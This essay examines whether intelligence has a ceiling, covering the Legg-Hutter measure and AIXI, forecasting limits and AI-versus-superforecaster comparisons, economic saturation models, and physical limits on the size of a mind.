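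- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
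- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that gets the full reward in the most complex environment and none in the others scores about 0.001. A generalist that gets half the reward in the two simpler environments and none in the third scores about 0.078, or 80 times as much. For the same reason, the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low.

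Some weighting of this kind is necessary, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter base theirs on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 on an intelligence test is 10, even though a more complicated polynomial fits those numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula.

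### Why AIXI comes top

The agent with the highest score is AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it might be, and gives simpler ones more weight. It updates these weights by the rules of probability as observations come in, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the hypotheses.

AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, because the score is an average of rewards over all computable environments and AIXI is the agent that maximises that average. Other agents can still do better in some environments. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone points to a series of $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" each time. A player who says yes gets the money, except in the thirteenth round, when a player who says yes gets shot. An intelligent player would have learned to say yes by then and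 would be shot, while a very dim one might survive by luck.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no algorithm can calculate what it would do. Its weights depend on the shortest program for each environment. To be sure a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and there is no general method for telling whether a program will finish or run forever.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can nevertheless get as close to the top score as you like, for a version of the measure in which distant rewards count for less. An agent could store in a table what AIXI would do in the first *k* steps and ignore the rest. But even if each step had only two possible observations, a table for 100 steps would need about 10^30 entries, and no general procedure exists for filling it in. The proof therefore offers no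 practical way to get close to the top score.

Leike and Hutter also found a deeper problem. The length of the shortest program depends on which idealised computer runs it. This choice has only a limited effect on pure prediction, but it can determine whether AIXI performs well or badly. One of their "bad" choices gives a very high initial weight to an environment in which any departure from a certain routine brings zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the routine and never discovers that departing from it would not have this effect. This AIXI could score close to the minimum when measured with a more ordinary choice of computer. With a suitably perverse choice, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

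These choices are artificial, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is only a relative standard of intelligence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can help. In Thompson sampling, for instance, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true.

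So a maximum exists in theory, at least once someone has fixed the measure, but we can infer little from it about where practical systems will stop. Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialised system, such as a large neural network, can beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, although AIXI must eventually win as the set becomes broader. Known algorithms can approximate AIXI from below, but the computing power that brute-force versions need grows very rapidly with each equal gain in score. Practical systems might therefore level off very far below the maximum because further gains would take too much computing power.

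Solomonoff induction, the method AIXI uses to predict, makes the fewest possible mistakes when averaged over all computable environments, so it is a natural candidate for Chollet's bound, the perfectly round ball. Nobody can calculate in general how close people are to this ideal, because it is uncomputable.

### When the last percent matters

The Legg-Hutter score can't exceed 1 because its designers capped the rewards. Many other measures also have a maximum, and progress near it always looks small. But as with chess ratings, the choice of scale matters. In Ord's example, one can measure a system by the percentage of answers it gets right, which can't exceed 100%, or by how long it runs on average before making a mistake, which has no upper limit.

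A system that improves from 99% to 99.99% reliability gains less than one percentage point. But it goes from failing once in 100 attempts to once in 10,000, so it runs a hundred times longer between failures. If it then became perfect, it would gain only another 0.01 percentage points, but the time between failures would become infinite. Ord compares this to a singularity in physics that appears only because of the choice of coordinates and disappears under a different choice.

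Chollet's claim that further improvement would be marginal therefore depends on how improvement is measured, and the natural measure depends on what the system is for. The last percent of accuracy matters most in long tasks. The table shows the chance of completing a task without a mistake, if mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them.

| Steps in the task | 99% reliable at each step | 99.99% reliable at each step |
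|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% |

The two systems are nearly interchangeable on a single question, but on a proof or program with a thousand steps, the 99% system almost always fails and the other usually succeeds. The last percent also matters when one failure would be a disaster, or when an opponent is looking for mistakes. It matters much less when mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. If someone can check each step and redo the wrong ones, the 99% system can complete the thousand-step task with about ten corrections.

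Even in Chollet's own analogy, which is about smoothness, improvement can be valuable long after a surface looks perfect. Noahpinion describes the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for the machines that print the most advanced chips. An ordinary mirror is pretty smooth, but it wouldn't work in these machines. If one of the Zeiss mirrors were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high.

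None of this rules out a limit to intelligence. A real ceiling would appear on both scales, which differ only in how much weight they give to progress below it.

### Did evolution stop near the limit?

One argument that there is a lot of room above human intelligence is that brains are more tightly constrained than computers. A brain has to run on the food its owner can find, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Nerve signals travel more than a million times slower than light. A data centre can use far more energy and fill several buildings, although heat and the speed of light limit it too. It would be surprising if the best brain that evolution could produce under its constraints were also close to the best possible mind.

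In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky also infers from the fossil record that extra brain tissue became more useful over the last few million years of hominid history. Natural selection should enlarge a brain until the benefit of a little more tissue no longer outweighs the burdens of higher energy use and more dangerous births, and over this period the balance shifted towards larger brains. Extra tissue 
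presumably became more useful because the brain's "software" was improving and could make better use of it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since brains would also have grown if the burdens had shrunk, for instance because of a better diet.

The counter-argument is that brain growth eventually stopped, so by the same logic there must have been a point after which the benefits of more brain tissue no longer outweighed its drawbacks, and evolution had already met diminishing returns. Chollet suggests this happened because a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them. He also mentions that people with very high IQs are more likely to suffer from certain mental illnesses. Yudkowsky replies that any biological system becomes less reliable outside its usual range, and that very clever chimpanzees would probably have more neurological disorders too.

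I think the halt in brain growth is good evidence against simply extending the hominid trend upwards. It is poor evidence of a limit on intelligence, because it depended on the burdens of a larger brain and the uses people had for one. Larger brains could spread only if they led to more surviving children, and people at the time couldn't use them for work such as designing chips. A machine that uses more electricity can be worth the expense for many other reasons.

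Chollet's essay also argues that if a better brain brought much greater power, people with exceptional IQs would have exceptional control over their circumstances, and mostly they don't. Yudkowsky answers that people are too similar for this to show much, just as the most intelligent chimpanzee would have been a poor guide to whether people could reach the Moon. Einstein didn't have a brain a hundred times larger than average, and couldn't have had much mental machinery that others lacked. If a new ability needed ten genetic parts, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for selection to favour the parts strongly. Complex abilities therefore tend to be shared by the whole species.

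This removes a reason to expect a low ceiling but doesn't show that the ceiling is high. Showing that would require an estimate of how far brains and computers are from optimal.

### How much computing power is left to gain?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) attempts to estimate this distance in terms of effective compute. Forethought calls it a rough research note and says it has limited confidence in the work. The note considers better software, better chips and more chips, but leaves out regulation and other human constraints.

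| Source of improvement | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | about 6 | 18 |
| Chip production, with solar energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 23 |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's energy | about 14 instead of 5 | 32 |

At the recent growth rate of about tenfold a year, the 23 orders of magnitude available on Earth would take 23 years to use up. Returns could diminish long before that, as Forethought points out.

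The software figure is the least certain. It starts from an estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning. Forethought projected that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would take 10^29. If each of those operations were as useful as one in the brain, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so matching a person would take five orders of magnitude of improvement. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 because brains aren't optimal either. People spend little of their time in focused study, much of what they learn from is of low quality, and evolution found the brain's algorithms by blind search. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

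The estimate for chips has a firmer basis. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, equal to *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit.
2. One joule can therefore pay for roughly 3 × 10^20 erasures.
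3. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Forethought allows 10, to cover the intermediate steps.
4. The limit is then about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.
5. Current chips manage about 10^13, so there is room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The allowance of 10 bits is generous. If a practical circuit had to erase 1,000 bits per operation, only about 4.5 orders of magnitude of improvement would be left. Forethought expects today's kind of chip to improve only about 200-fold, so most of the gain would require a different technology. But Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, so a reversible computer, whose steps could all run backwards, might do better.

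For chip production, Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise about a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold, for a combined factor of about 300,000. Collecting the Sun's entire energy output would multiply that by another billion.

### Why effective compute isn't intelligence

Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute amount to a trillionfold increase in useful computation. Ability may rise much more slowly than computing power, as it has in chess and weather prediction, so this doesn't mean that a system would become a trillion times as intelligent, if that phrase means anything. If every tenfold increase in compute brought an equal step in ability, the total would be 12 steps. Depending on the size of a step, that could be enough to pass every human expert or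 could make little difference.

The extra compute could also go into running more copies of a system without making it more capable. Ord notes that even unlimited effective compute might not help today's kinds of AI much in fields where nobody can reliably score the answers.

Forethought's figures don't directly contradict Chollet either. Chollet's ratio has more to do with how much a learner gets out of limited experience, while Forethought counts computation. A brain could be nearly optimal at learning from a few examples and still use far more operations than necessary. Forethought also expects some of the gain over the brain to come from more and better training data, which would make a learner more capable without improving its conversion ratio.

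## On which problems does more intelligence stop being useful?

An AI could keep getting more capable long after the extra capability stopped making much difference. Some problems leave little for a better reasoner to find. Others also require machines, materials or patients, which run short before intelligence does.

### Error that no reasoner can remove

Suppose a party has a 70% chance of winning an election, given everything anyone could find out today. Forecasting tournaments often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the party wins and 0.49 if it loses, an average of 0.21. Saying 60% averages 0.22, and saying 50% averages 0.25. No forecast averages less than 0.21. This is the irreducible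 error, the part of the prediction error that no reasoner could remove with the information available.

In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Better reasoning can shrink only the second term. In the example, a forecaster who is off by ten percentage points loses only 0.01, so it would take very many elections to tell a perfect forecaster from a fairly good one.

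Irreducible error depends on the information available. If a new poll justified raising the party's chance to 90%, the irreducible error would fall to 0.09. A clever forecaster may be better at choosing which poll to commission, but someone still has to conduct it. Noahpinion quotes Clifford Sosin making much the same point, that a smarter reasoner is better at filling the gaps between known facts, but this doesn't produce new facts.

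### What chaos does to a forecast

In a chaotic system, even new information helps less and less, because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose thermometers are off by a quarter of a degree, the forecast error doubles at a fixed interval, and the forecast is useless once it is off by 8 degrees. The error grows from 0.25 to 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 degrees, so the forecast lasts five intervals.

Now make the thermometers a thousand times more precise. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts about 15 intervals instead of five. Another thousandfold improvement extends it to about 25. Measuring a million times more precisely has made the forecast last only five times as long. The number of intervals is

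log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error)

and the logarithm is what makes progress so slow. If the error grew by a fixed amount each day instead, as it does with a clock that runs slightly slow, a thousandfold gain in precision would make the forecast last a thousand times longer.

According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead. A superintelligence might forecast better within those 15 days, but even with far better instruments it could perhaps extend the limit by only a few days. Chaos limits what people can do about the weather less than it limits forecasting. An engineer can design a roof that withstands any likely storm without knowing when the storm will come.

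### Are the best human forecasters already near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many important areas have a high irreducible error, meaning error that no amount of intelligence can remove, and that people are already close to that limit. Their claim is about how useful more capability would be, since they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They think machines beat people easily at chess because people are slow, and that speed matters in few real tasks. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow tools for the fast parts.

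"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Existing tests provide little evidence on the persuasion claim, because subjects lose almost nothing by giving in. In one test, the most they could lose was a £20 bonus, which went to charity.

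The forecasting claim is much easier to test. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that "superforecasters" (the best performers in forecasting tournaments) could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Most people are therefore evidently far from any limit, but Narayanan and Kapoor's claim depends on whether it is possible to forecast better than the superforecasters.

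The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared AI systems with its own professional forecasters since 2024. In the early 2026 comparison, described in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professionals answered 99 questions on subjects such as politics, economics and technology. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, but the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten of 173 bots that had done best on other questions and combined their forecasts into one.

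The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the professionals' probability for it. A score of zero means a tie. The last column of the table converts the scores back into ratios.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' typical probability for the actual outcome, relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
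| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest gap between professionals and bots is far too small to show that the professionals were ahead (p = 0.935). The spring results were compatible with anything from a modest lead for the professionals to a small one for the bots. Individual professionals still do better than this suggests. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

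ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows a similar trend. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) found that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best models. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On questions that also appear on prediction platforms, a system from Cassi AI ranked slightly higher than the superforecasters' median forecast.

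However, the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, and on different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AIs were compared with human performance at a single point in the past. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair, and the Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. But Metaculus used fresh human forecasts on the same questions and also found a near tie, so the old baseline is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

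A bigger problem is that the AIs could see other people's forecasts. On questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench gives forecasters the platform's own probability from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, compared 527 entries with that probability. It found that 442 did significantly worse than if they had copied it, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Without the platforms' probabilities, the benchmark's own simple models scored barely better than answering 50% every time.

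### What a tie would mean

The best human forecasters, the best AIs and the prediction markets are now about equally accurate. This may be because they are all near the irreducible error. But they also draw on the same news and one another's forecasts, which would make their accuracy similar wherever the limit was. The similarity could also be temporary, since an AI that is going to overtake people has to match them first.

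We can't tell from the scores which of these is right. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.083. A perfect forecaster would get the same score if every event had a 91% chance of turning out one way. The events may have been that uncertain, or the superforecasters may have missed something. The surest way to show that some of a forecaster's error was removable is to get a better score on the same questions. The market scored 0.100 on these, so the superforecasters apparently removed some of its error, though 57 questions aren't many.

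There are signs that AI forecasting systems can still improve. A forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that the systems still can't open some web pages, are sometimes too confident and sometimes misapply the rules of probability. If a system can match the best human forecasters while making avoidable mistakes, that level is probably not the limit. The systems can also do research in half an hour that would take the forecaster a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

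In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time. Other AIs took second and fifth place. This is weaker evidence than the matches against professionals, because the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. But it does show how little time and money strong forecasting now takes, since the winner's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

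These competitions mostly ask about events a few months away. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) lists kinds of question on which AI forecasters remain unproven, including what will happen decades from now and what would happen if a government adopted some policy. AIs from a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions like the policy one than on ordinary questions. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. One such miss proves little, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated misses in the same direction suggest that a better method would have removed some of the error.

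So far, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI doesn't meaningfully outperform teams of skilled people at forecasting, but their explanation has much less support. It will seem much more plausible if the bots stay level with the professionals for several years while AI keeps improving at other tasks. A clear and lasting lead for the bots would refute it, unless the lead came only from what Narayanan and Kapoor call minor human limitations, such as poor calibration. They weren't sure how much allowance to make for these limitations.

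### Regularities that don't fit in a human head

Any estimate of the limit that starts from human performance assumes that people can see most of the patterns that exist. This assumption would be false if there are what Noah Smith calls "cloud laws", regularities too complex and diffuse for a person to grasp. Such laws would look like noise to people, so a machine could reduce some of the error that forecasters now consider irreducible.

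Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that people couldn't solve the problem by working together, because someone would have to notice the pattern and then put it into words for everyone else. If the pattern depends on thousands of small influences, and no part of it makes sense separately, it would be lost when someone simplified it enough to explain in conversation. Smith also uses this argument to answer Chollet's view that people with tools are close to the upper limit of intelligence.

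Smith's most practical example is knowledge that an organisation has but no single member does. Nobody at Zeiss could fully explain how it makes its mirrors for chip-making machines, because the method consists of a vast number of small tricks, and different employees know different ones. Chinese rare-earth refiners have spent four decades accumulating similar tricks. Smith imagines a refinery that uses cameras and sensors to record everything its workers do, so that an AI can find small improvements and test them one after another. This wouldn't require much more raw intelligence than people have, only the ability to process a lot of data quickly.

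Smith's idea is a better reason to expect surprises in materials and manufacturing than in geopolitics, because learning a complex law takes many examples. Language models learned the regularities of language from an enormous amount of text, and a refinery or a wind tunnel can produce as much data as researchers want to record. Elections and wars are rare and differ from one another in important ways, so even if they follow a complex law, there may never be enough examples to learn it from.

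### Do cleverer people achieve more?

People differ in cognitive ability, so we can check whether its benefits level off near the top. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used Swedish records on 59,000 men who had taken a compulsory test for military service. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. Occupational prestige showed a similar but weaker pattern.

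The study compares the average ability of men at each level of income, so it doesn't show that extra ability brings no extra income. Suppose every standard deviation of ability adds €10,000 a year, however able a person already is, and one person in a hundred earns an extra million by luck. The top 1% would then be the lucky ones, and their average ability would be the same as everyone else's, even though extra ability would still add just as much to each of their incomes. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023) account of the study, luck and social background probably play a major role among top earners, and the data cover only men, only Sweden and only cognitive skills.

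The plateau itself is also disputed. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, written partly in response, finds that the relationship gets steeper near the top. It reports this both for average earnings at each level of ability and for average ability at each level of earnings.

Research on gifted children is also evidence against a threshold. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth follows more than 5,000 Americans whom talent searches identified in early adolescence between 1972 and 1997. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) reports that even within the top 1% in quantitative reasoning, differences in ability at about age 13 predicted differences in education, careers and creative work decades later. People with greater ability tended to achieve more, and their relative strengths in mathematical, verbal and spatial ability predicted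 the field they did it in.

The top 1% covers over a third of the whole range of ability, from an IQ of about 137 to more than 200 (Lubinski, 2016). An easy test would hide the differences within this group, so the talent searches gave the children a university entrance test, the SAT. Members of the most able group had scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics, or 630 in the verbal section, before they turned 13. Ordinary accomplishments, such as getting a degree, would also hide these differences, so the researchers looked at rare ones.

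The two results are compatible. Ability could keep adding to what people discover or invent while luck and family background determine who earns the highest salaries. Inventions seem the better measure of whether intelligence stops being useful, because a salary also depends on bargaining and on what other people earn.

We can't infer much from either result about minds outside the human range, because both studies covered only people doing work designed by and for people. The benefits of ability might level off within that range but rise again for a mind that could consider 500 variables at once, or they might still be rising at an IQ of 160 and stop soon afterwards.

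### Intelligence saturation

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu cite the Swedish study as one sign that the returns to intelligence diminish, but their main argument would hold even if every gain in ability made people better thinkers. They argue that intelligence can at most make the best possible use of the things that act on the physical world, such as arms, excavators and factories. Once nothing is wasted, more intelligence adds nothing unless there are more arms or excavators to direct.

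*The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, a shorter version for general readers, gives the example of a baseball player at bat. A better brain would predict the ball's path more accurately, but some balls would still be out of reach. Other cases are less extreme. AI might write perfect lesson plans, but pupils still need a classroom and someone to manage it. A new drug needs trials in human patients, however good the idea behind it.

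To model this, they treat total output Y as a combination of physical output P and intelligence output I:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ reflects the importance of the physical part. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). When the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, so adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

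With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

Y = 2 ÷ (1/P + 1/I)

Suppose P stays at 1. If intelligence, I, is also 1, output is 1. Raising I to 10 gives 2 ÷ 1.1, or 1.82, and raising it to 100 gives 2 ÷ 1.01, or 1.98. The first tenfold increase adds 0.82 to output, and the second adds only 0.16. Output never passes 2, however high I goes.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity, as the next table shows. It again uses equal weights and holds physical output at 1.

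| Elasticity of substitution | Output if intelligence is 10 | If it is 100 | If it is 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 31.6 | None |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.3 | 266 | None |

Kording and Marinescu use 0.6 as their baseline, which implies a ceiling, but nobody has measured how easily intelligence can replace physical work across an economy. They take the figure from estimates for capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital roughly resembles the physical input and labour the intelligent one. The analogy is loose because factory labour is physical as well as mental. They acknowledge this, and present the model partly as a way to turn a disagreement about outcomes into one about numbers that researchers could measure.

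The ceiling also depends on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is the physical input, P, divided by its weight, τ. If that weight is 0.1 instead of 0.5, output can grow tenfold before it levels off. The economy would change enormously before reaching that plateau.

Kording and Marinescu also point to modest economic effects so far. Computers and communications technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual growth, even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. In a survey of American adults from late 2024, generative AI saved its users 5.4% of their time, or 1.4% across the whole population. These figures fit saturation and slow adoption equally well, and the AI of 2024 was far weaker than today's. Yet Noahpinion observes that productivity is still growing at a decent but unremarkable rate, even though AI can now settle famous problems in mathematics. It cites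 the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who blames governance and other frictions. Governments and firms can remove such frictions, whereas saturation would persist however well they adapted.

### Can AI add to the physical side?

The model has a ceiling only while physical output stays fixed. A reader of Kording and Marinescu's shorter article objected that an intelligent enough system could design robots and ways to manufacture them that would quickly increase its influence on the physical world.

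AI could start to raise physical output without robots, by directing people who do physical work. Many of them now have poor instructions or work in badly run firms. Suppose good direction made each manual worker twice as productive, better management tripled what firms got from the same workers and equipment, and the number of manual workers doubled as office workers changed jobs. Physical output would rise 12-fold, and in the example with a ceiling of 2, the ceiling would rise to 24. Gains like these happen only once, because there are limits to how efficiently people can work and how many workers there are.

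Robots that build more robots could keep going for longer. In 2022, American manufacturing produced about half as much value as its buildings and equipment were worth. If all of that value could go into new factories, the buildings and equipment would double in about two years. This estimate is optimistic because much of what factories make is not equipment for other factories, but it is also pessimistic because AI would presumably run the factories better.

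Kording and Marinescu accept that progress in robotics could make physical labour much easier to replace, but they expect that progress to be slow. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, only around 5% a year, and the decline is slowing. By contrast, they estimate that the price of using AI for a given task halves about every six months. But people designed these industrial robots, mostly for narrow jobs that a machine with little intelligence could do. Better AI would make the same robot useful for far more tasks, so past prices may be a poor guide to how quickly robots could spread.

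The next table shows how output would change over ten years at different rates of physical growth if intelligence grew tenfold a year. Output starts at 1, the weights are still equal, and the elasticity is still 0.5.

| Growth of the physical input | Physical input after ten years | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| 3.4% a year, as for American capital since 1987 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
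| Doubles every six years | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Doubles every two years | 32 | 64 |
| Doubles every year | 1,024 | 2,048 |

In every row, output ends at about twice the physical input, although intelligence has grown ten-billionfold. So once the physical input can grow, saturation limits how fast output can keep growing rather than how large it can get, because output can't keep growing faster than the physical input. If AI could make the number of robots double every year, output could still grow much faster than any economy ever has.

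It is very uncertain how fast the physical side could grow. Large manufacturing construction projects take more than two years on average, according to the shorter article. Better planning might shorten this, but builders would still have to wait for concrete to set and machines to arrive. Genewein and colleagues say that the form and scale of AI's interfaces with the world will matter greatly, but their paper makes no forecasts about robotics. They also caution that even a superintelligence might be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate.

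Prediction also depends on the physical world, because new facts come from instruments, surveys and trials. An AI that had learned everything it could from the existing data on a disease would need more patients or better measurements to learn more, and a faster or cleverer AI would have to wait for them too. AI research is limited in a similar way, because its experiments run on chips that somebody has to build.

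## How large can a single mind grow before it has to divide?

Even with an unlimited supply of chips, an AI may be unable to use them all as a single mind. Signals take time to cross a large machine, and the faster its parts work, the more computation they do before a signal arrives from the far side. Physics therefore limits how large a mind can be at a given speed. Present AI models reach other limits long before this one, mostly because of how people design and train them.

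### What counts as one mind

Here, a system is one mind if its parts share information fast enough, relative to how fast they work, to act on the same information. A driver who hears a siren and sees a gap in the traffic combines the two almost at once. By contrast, two offices that exchange letters monthly could each spend weeks acting on something the other has already found to be false.

One way to measure this is the time a signal takes to cross the system divided by the time one part takes for a step of work. Sandberg's blog post on planet-sized computers, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, gives rough estimates of this ratio. Signals in a human brain take between a few milliseconds and about 100 milliseconds, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so the ratio is between about 0.1 and 10. In a microprocessor it is about 0.3. If the ratio were a million, each part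 would take a million steps before it received a signal from the other side.

This is only a working definition. Genewein and colleagues avoid drawing a sharp line between individuals and collectives, and allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies. Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, proposes a stricter test, for a conscious mind. It assumes that a moment of experience needs an instant at which all its physical ingredients are present together, and that the places holding them exchange signals in both directions within that moment. It follows that

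D ≤ κvθ

where D is the diameter of the mind, v is the speed of its signals and θ is the length of the moment. The factor κ is 1 if every part exchanges signals with a central hub, and ½ if every part does so directly with every other. With a moment of 20 milliseconds and signals at 10 metres per second, the mind could be 20 centimetres across with a hub and 10 without. Beyond that, Bennett argues, one gets only "a bigger committee".

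Bennett accepts that the bound fails if either assumption is wrong. The bound also has little bearing on how capable a system can be, since a system might solve problems extremely well without unified moments of experience.

### The speed of light

Sandberg derives a similar limit without mentioning consciousness. In a ball of radius R, the longest path is 2R, so a signal at the speed of light, c, needs 2R/c seconds to cross it. If the signal has to arrive within one processing cycle of length t, then 2R/c must be less than t, and therefore

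R < tc/2

If a signal also has to return from the far side within the cycle, it travels twice as far and the limit falls to tc/4. Bostrom's limit of 0.11 cubic metres for a brain uses the same formula, with the speed of nerve signals in place of the speed of light.

The table applies the formula to several machines. It assumes that a human-like mind takes a tenth of a second for each step of thinking.

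| System | Processing cycle | Largest radius | Largest radius with a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer with a nanosecond cycle | 1 nanosecond | 15 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Human-like mind, sped up a million times | 0.1 microseconds | 15 m | 7.5 m |
| Planet-sized computer, 25 cycles a second | 0.04 seconds | 6,000 km | 3,000 km |
| Human-like mind at ordinary speed | 0.1 seconds | 15,000 km | 7,500 km |

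The larger a mind is, the slower it has to run. Doubling the length of its cycle doubles the radius the mind can have, which makes room for eight times as many parts. Each part works half as fast, so the whole does four times as much work per second but takes only half as many sequential steps. Which size is better depends on whether a problem needs a long chain of reasoning or a lot of work done at once.

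The limit still allows a very large mind. A mind running a million times faster than a person would do a thousand years of human thinking in about nine hours. According to the table, it would have to fit in a ball 30 metres across, which has about ten million times the volume of a human brain.

### Heat

The parts of a computer also give off heat, and a larger ball has more volume for each square metre of surface. Suppose that every cubic metre produces P watts, and that the ball cools only by radiating from its surface at an absolute temperature T. Heat production and cooling balance when

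P × (4/3)πR³ = σT⁴ × 4πR²

so the largest possible radius is 3σT⁴/P. Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units.

Sandberg's blog post sets T at 3,600 kelvins, above which ordinary matter melts. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, roughly the power density of a computer chip, the ball could have a radius of up to 29 centimetres. At the much lower power density of a brain, it could reach 2 kilometres. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) suggests a lower working limit of about 1,000 kelvins. Because the maximum radius depends on the fourth power of the temperature, it falls to less than 2 millimetres for the chip-like ball and about 12 metres for the brain-like one.

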